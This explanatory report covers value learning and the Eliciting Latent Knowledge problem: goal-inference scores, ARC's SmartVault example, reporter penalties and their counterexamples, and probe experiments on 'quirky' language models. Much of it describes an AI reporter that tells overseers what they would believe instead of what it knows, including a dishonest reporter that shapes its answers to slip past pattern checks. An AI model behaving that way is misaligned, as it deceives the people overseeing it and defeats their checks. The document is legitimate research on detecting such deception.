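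The assumption that people are rational is very easy to state, and it rules out −R without settling anything about carbon-14. But it doesn't rule out R_π, which rewards a person for doing whatever they do. Everyone is perfectly rational under R_π, so the more strongly an agent assumes that people are rational, the better R_π looks. The assumption can also be wrong about part of someone's life, such as a gambler's attempts to win back losses.

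Armstrong and Mindermann hope that a small number of assumptions will be enough for an agent to learn the rest from data. Armstrong later developed the idea into a research agenda, which he discussed on the Future of Life Institute's *AIAP* podcast. The AI does most of the inference about preferences, but people have to supply the right definitions and assumptions. The designer no longer chooses between readings one by one, but still chooses the assumptions that determine which readings remain.

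### Scoring goals by the skill they explain

Kosoy (2023), in *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, proposes a way to infer a utility function from an agent's policy that doesn't simply prefer the shortest explanation. For a fixed set of beliefs about the world, the score of a policy π is

g(π) = max over U of [min K(π′) − K(U)],

where the minimum covers every policy π′ that does at least as well as π on the utility function U. The best candidates for the agent's goal are the utility functions that reach this maximum or come close to it. A goal scores well if it is short to describe but doing as well as the agent does takes a long program.

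Suppose π takes 10,000 bits to describe, the intended utility function takes 300, and any policy that does as well on that function takes at least 9,000. All the figures in this example are made up, but they illustrate how the score applies to the readings that caused problems earlier.

| Utility function | Shortest policy that does as well as π | Bits for the function | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
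| Intended U | 9,000 | 300 | 8,700 |
| Zero everywhere | 20 | 5 | 15 |
| R_π | 10,000 | about 10,000 | about 0 |
| −R_π | 20 | about 10,000 | about −10,000 |
| −U | 20 | 305 | −285 |

R_π fails because describing it takes as many bits as describing the behaviour it is supposed to explain. The negated goal −U fails because the person does so badly at it that a trivial policy would do just as well. The score therefore rules out every wrong reading in the red-light example without anyone having to say what the person's goals are for.

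One way to infer a person's goals is to assume that they are whatever the person pursues with the most elaborate skill. This is reasonable for a chess player, but less so for a smoker who wants to quit yet has become very good at finding cigarettes late at night. Armstrong and Mindermann warn against this kind of inference, noting that failing to reach a goal doesn't mean wanting to fail.

Kosoy wants to use the idea in an AI that would find the agents around it, work out which one is its user, and infer that user's utility function from the program the user runs. The AI would discard any hypothesis about the universe that contains no user or more than one, then maximise expected utility over the rest. Kosoy calls the proposal fairly speculative.

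In the discussion of *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, a reader pointed out that a short program can be an excellent optimiser and still get a low score. The program needs only a general method for choosing good actions, a description of the goal, and an enormous limit on computing time, which a few symbols can express. Kosoy replied that she knew of this problem, regarded the score as a toy model, and expected a realistic version to also count computing time.

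The score also depends on what the person believes. Kosoy notes that if the agent has to infer beliefs and utilities together, some changes to both leave every decision the same. Someone who buys flood insurance may think a flood has a 1% chance and would cost them 100, or a 10% chance and would cost them 10. If nothing else is at stake, the expected loss is 1 either way.

Kosoy had also conjectured that if two utility functions make the same policy optimal, they must be essentially the same. Another reader questioned this with the example of an AI that plays Go, whose winning strategy should stay the same if some strange board position is worth −1.01 instead of −1. Kosoy agreed that the conjecture was false as she had stated it. If any utility function is changed to zero after an action the agent never takes, the agent's policy is still optimal. She suggested that other versions of the conjecture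 might hold.

Maximin makes this gap more serious. Suppose all utilities lie between 0 and 1, and let U′ equal U except that everything is worth zero after one action the person never takes. The person does as well on U′ as on U, and no other policy does better on U′ than it did on U. U′ therefore scores lower than U by at most the number of extra bits needed to describe the action. If that takes 30 bits, U′ scores at least 8,670 in the example above, so any reasonable cut-off keeps it. Every action the person never takes has a reading like this, and if the agent keeps all these readings, under maximin it can do only what the person would have done.

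## Translating an AI's knowledge into human terms: simplicity and speed as tests

A person's behaviour and a preference for simplicity were not enough to identify what the person wants. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety research group, published *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), which tests whether simplicity can help solve a translation problem with a more definite answer. People want to learn a plain fact, such as whether a diamond is still in its vault, from an AI that predicts the world using a model they can't read.

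### A diamond in a vault

An AI operates the SmartVault, an imaginary building full of sensors and machinery for stopping thieves. One part of the AI, the predictor, uses the video so far and a possible sequence of actions to predict what the camera will show next. The AI then looks for actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Many of these action sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. A video might look good only because a fake diamond is on the pedestal or because someone has tampered with the camera.

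The predictor can predict a faked video correctly only if it accounts for the tampering somewhere in its calculations. Christiano and colleagues want to extract this information with a second part, the reporter, which reads the predictor's calculations and answers questions about what happened. People can train the reporter only on cases where they are sure of the answer.

Suppose that the predictor and the people both reason with Bayes nets, which are networks of variables linked by probabilities. A person's network might have one variable for where the diamond is, with values such as "in the vault" and "in a robber's pack". The predictor's network might instead have a variable for what is at each point in space. Two very different reporters could then learn to answer the training questions:

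- The direct translator works out the person's variables from the predictor's variables. To locate the diamond, it checks the points in space until it finds one.
- The human simulator takes only the video and the actions from the predictor, and works out what a person who saw them would believe.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers in training, because people know what happened in every training case. After a theft that nobody could notice on video, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe.

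Christiano and colleagues consider only mistakes this clear. They set aside borderline cases, such as a thief who replaces the diamond's atoms one at a time over many years, so a reporter doesn't have to settle anything like the carbon-14 question. They think plain answers may be enough for safety, because people who stay safe can work out the harder questions later.

Better training cases can rule out some bad reporters, but not all. Suppose the vault's camera has 100 software flaws that a person could discover. Someone who deliberately exploits flaw 9 knows that the video is false, while an observer who checks only flaws 12, 17 and 90 doesn't. Training on the first person's answers would penalise a reporter that simulates the observer. But a reporter could avoid that penalty by simulating an observer who checks all 100 flaws, and it would still miss an attack based on physics that no person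 understands.

### Three penalties and how they fail

Christiano and colleagues can't tell the two reporters apart by their answers, so they look at how each one produces its answers. They add a penalty to the training score, then search for a case where the wrong reporter gets the smaller penalty. The case only has to be possible, because they want a method that works for any predictor.

The first test penalises complexity. The simulator has to contain a person's whole understanding of the world, while the translator only has to define human concepts in the predictor's terms, so the translator should be shorter. But the translator can get longer as the predictor's model becomes more complex, while the simulator's length depends only on the person's model. If the predictor works with physical fields, the translator may have to connect fields to atoms, atoms to molecules, and molecules to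 solid objects. With enough layers, the translator becomes longer than the simulator, even if it answers only one kind of question.

Christiano and colleagues make this precise with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are alive or dead and change according to three fixed rules. The predictor tracks every cell. People see only the number of live cells in large blocks, and explain the changing counts by imagining objects that move, flicker or stay still. The translator must store the exact pattern of cells for each kind of object, so its length grows in proportion to the number of cells. The simulator needs only the rules for how objects behave, and the length of these rules grows more slowly.

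The next table uses made-up figures. There are ten kinds of object, each cell in a pattern takes one bit to describe, and the simulator's length stays fixed for simplicity.

| Cells in each object | Direct translator | Human simulator | Shorter reporter |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1,000 bits | 20,000 bits | translator |
| 1,000 | 10,000 bits | 20,000 bits | translator |
| 10,000 | 100,000 bits | 20,000 bits | simulator |

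The shorter reporter is the right one only for objects with fewer than 2,000 cells. People who see only total counts don't know how many cells an object has, so they can't tell whether the shorter reporter is the right one for it.

A penalty on computation time has a similar problem. It should favour the translator, which can look up results the predictor has already calculated, while the simulator has to work through a person's model for every question. But in the Game of Life, the translator has to compare every cell in a pattern, so it is slower than the simulator when objects are large. Similarly, if a predictor has 10¹³ variables, the translator may have to read a great many of them to answer even a simple question.

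Some reasoning in the person's model is extremely slow, such as working out what an encrypted message says. But that may be too hard for both reporters, which would give the translator no advantage. Christiano and colleagues regard this counterexample as less conclusive than the earlier ones because they can't rule out a set of training cases so demanding that translating is the fastest way to answer them.

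Christiano and colleagues' third penalty counts all the computation behind the variables a reporter reads, as well as the reporter's own computation. The simulator can't answer without the video, which is the last thing the predictor calculates, but the translator can use earlier variables that describe the diamond itself. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen later rips. The translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated the theft, but the simulator can't answer until the predictor has calculated whether the rip will be visible.

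The counterexample is a thief who tampers with the camera first and takes the diamond only if nobody can notice. After the tampering, people are certain to believe the diamond is safe, but it is not yet certain whether the thief will take it. A reporter could save time by stopping as soon as it can show either that the diamond is safe or that people will believe it is. It would then answer "safe" before the theft has happened.

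### Checking one reporter against many cases

Christiano and colleagues also consider penalising reporters that would work with many different predictors. The simulator would, because it needs only the video, whereas the translator depends on the details of one predictor. But a simulator could avoid the penalty by storing a description of the intended predictor and giving nonsense answers whenever it detects a different one. That would take little space if the predictor has a short description, as the rules of the Game of Life do. Christiano and colleagues leave the question partly open, because a realistic predictor also needs a long description of the starting conditions.

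They also look for suspicious patterns across many answers. Suppose the vault normally has a 1% chance of stopping a thief, and there is a 1% chance that tampering hides the theft. Repeatedly reading one part of the computer's memory raises the chance of tampering to 49%, but people don't know this. The diamond then looks safe in about half of all cases.

The simulator reproduces people's belief that tampering and a successful defence are equally likely, so it reports each in about 25% of cases and almost never reports both. If the two were independent, they would occur together in about 6% of cases. The direct translator reports tampering in 49% of cases and a successful defence in 1%, without this negative correlation. A designer could therefore penalise reporters whose answers show the correlation.

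A dishonest reporter could adjust its answers to hide the pattern. It would need to know where people's beliefs are wrong, but a model only twice as large as a person's might be enough for that. If the predictor is 10¹² times as large as the person's model, this could still take much less computation than translating. Christiano and colleagues say their argument is far from conclusive. They also think de Blanc's method of matching predictions has a similar counterexample. In 2021 Christiano gave perhaps a 50% chance that a solution for every possible predictor exists.

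### Acting only when every reporter agrees

In practice, Christiano and colleagues would train many reporters with different penalties and reject a plan if any of them reports tampering. They reason that a reporter that does well in training but fails elsewhere is probably doing something like simulating a person, so an alarming answer deserves attention even if only one reporter gives it. They warn that this reasoning fails if training pushes reporters to give alarming answers or to differ from each other for its own sake.

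This rule is a simple form of maximin. A plan scores 1 under a reporter that outputs "safe" for the diamond and 0 under one that doesn't, while doing nothing scores somewhere in between. The agent therefore acts only if every surviving reporter outputs "safe". The following example is this report's extension of the proposal.

Suppose the candidate set contains the direct translator, the human simulator and a third reporter, the alarmist. The alarmist copies the simulator in situations similar to the training cases and answers "unsafe" in all others.

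| Situation | Translator | Simulator | Alarmist | Choice without alarmist | Choice with alarmist |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar plan, diamond stays | safe | safe | safe | act | act |
| Familiar plan, obvious theft | unsafe | unsafe | unsafe | reject | reject |
| Unfamiliar plan, hidden theft | unsafe | safe | unsafe | reject | reject |
| Unfamiliar plan, diamond stays | safe | safe | unsafe | act | reject |

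Without the alarmist, the agent gets all four cases right. The translator exposes the hidden theft, and nobody had to know in advance which of the two reporters was honest. Adding the alarmist makes the agent reject every unfamiliar plan. Since all three reporters agree in familiar situations, the translator then has no effect on the agent's choices. This is a serious loss for the SmartVault, whose usefulness comes from plans that people couldn't have devised or followed.

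A limit on length may not remove the alarmist. Adding a test for unfamiliar situations can turn any reporter that fits the training answers into an alarmist. Suppose this test takes 500 bits. In the last row of the Game of Life table, an alarmist built from the simulator takes 20,500 bits and the translator takes 100,000, so any limit that keeps the translator also keeps the alarmist. In the first row, the translator takes 1,000 bits and the shortest alarmist takes 1,500. A limit of 1,200 would leave only the translator, but then the designer has picked the shortest reporter and doesn't need a rule about agreement.

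Between these extremes, pruning and caution can work together. If the simulator takes 20,000 bits and the translator 20,300, a limit of 20,400 keeps both and removes the alarmist. The agent would catch the hidden theft even though the simulator, the wrong reporter, is shorter than the translator. But this works only when the translator is less than 500 bits longer than the shortest reporter, and the designer would have to set the limit between the lengths of the translator and the alarmist without knowing which reporter is which.

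Christiano and colleagues would probably object to the alarmist, since they ignore reporters with arbitrary exceptions, such as one that answers correctly until 2022 and then says "banana". They expect ordinary penalties on complexity to remove such reporters. That is reasonable when training selects a single reporter, because the alarmist loses if it is even slightly worse than the best one. But under a rule that requires reporters to agree, the alarmist matters unless the designer removes it completely. Its exception is also less arbitrary than "banana", since treating unfamiliar situations as dangerous is a common form of caution.

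Demonstrating one harmless plan would rule out only the alarmists that reject that plan, as with Cohen and Hutter's strange models. A more selective alarm might depend on how the predictor reaches its conclusion rather than on how unusual the situation is. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* returns to the vault problem with a similar approach, aiming to separate predictions that the diamond will really stay from predictions that it will only appear to stay.

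### Why perfect answers may not be enough

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) model the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. They define an honest answer as the value that the AI considers most probable given what it observes. An evaluator rewards each answer that matches the evaluator's own best guess. Their version of the human simulator is an "evaluation simulator", which reports whatever the evaluator would believe. They call an agent capable if it earns the highest possible expected reward in each set of circumstances it faces.

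The first result applies when an evaluator's training feedback contains mistakes that an agent can learn to predict. Every fully capable agent is then the evaluation simulator, because copying the mistakes scores higher. For example, if people predictably misjudge 5 of 10,000 training cases, the simulator matches all 10,000 of their answers, while an honest reporter matches only 9,995.

The second result, Theorem 5.2, applies even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training. Suppose the evaluator would make mistakes elsewhere, and the training method does not favour one agent over another when both are equally capable on the training cases. The honest agent and the evaluation simulator earn the same reward in training, so the method may produce either one. Friedl and colleagues give the example of an AI trained on correctly labelled computer programs. It could learn which programs work,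 or which ones an engineer would say work, and these differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to spot.

The theorem doesn't rule out simplicity as a test. It requires a method to be indifferent between agents that behave alike, and a method that favors shorter or faster reporters isn't. But the theorem gives no reason to expect the shorter reporter to be honest. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the AI and its developers describe the world with the same variables. This excludes cases like the Game of Life, where the translator was so long because people think in objects and the predictor works with cells. Their paper contains no experiments.

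*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) bears more directly on the test, although it isn't about reporters. It treats learning as a search for the shortest total description of the training data, counting both the rule and whatever the rule fails to explain. It shows that which features are learned depends on the amount of data. A short rule with some errors can give the shortest total description when there is little data, but more data can justify a longer, more accurate rule.

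We can apply the same reasoning to the vault with made-up numbers. Suppose the translator is 1,000 bits longer than the simulator, the simulator gets one training case in 100 wrong, and correcting each mistake takes 10 bits. With 5,000 cases, the corrections take 500 bits, so the simulator still has the shorter total description. With 50,000 cases, they take 5,000 bits, and the translator's total is shorter. More data therefore helps if it includes correctly labelled thefts that the simulator misses. If the simulator gets every training case right, it needs no corrections, and its description stays shorter however much data we add.

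### Experiments with language models

Some knowledge in language models seems easy to read. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from “Quirky” Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used 12 datasets to train models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in a question. They then trained linear probes, very simple reporters that calculate a weighted sum of a model's internal numbers. Probes in the middle layers usually recovered the correct answer even when the model gave a wrong one.

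This is encouraging for two of the penalties, because a linear probe is short and the middle layers come before the model's final output. It suggests that simple reporters can work when a model represents a fact simply. Christiano and colleagues already expected such cases to be manageable, and worried instead about concepts that only a very complicated function of a model's calculations can recover.

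*MechELK* (2026) adds a stage that checks whether the internal features it finds have a causal role. Its tests include 1,200 factual questions for "quirky" models and 817 questions on which models trained on human writing tend to repeat falsehoods. It measures both the share of correct answers and how often a method falsely reports hidden knowledge. The second measure would expose a reporter that always reports hidden knowledge, at least on the cases tested.

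The falsehood questions can also expose a reporter that repeats popular mistakes. But experimenters can score the reporters only if they know the right answers, so a reporter that simulates a very well-informed person could do as well on these tests as one that translates what the model knows.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) tries to overcome this limit without choosing a reporter by its length or speed. It trains a language model on feedback from evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each evaluator is. After training, the developers ask for the answer that an ideal evaluator would approve. In the vault example, the training might include evaluators with one camera, five cameras and twenty. The model could conclude that an ideal evaluator knows where the diamond is or that one has a thousand cameras, and the training answers might fit both conclusions.
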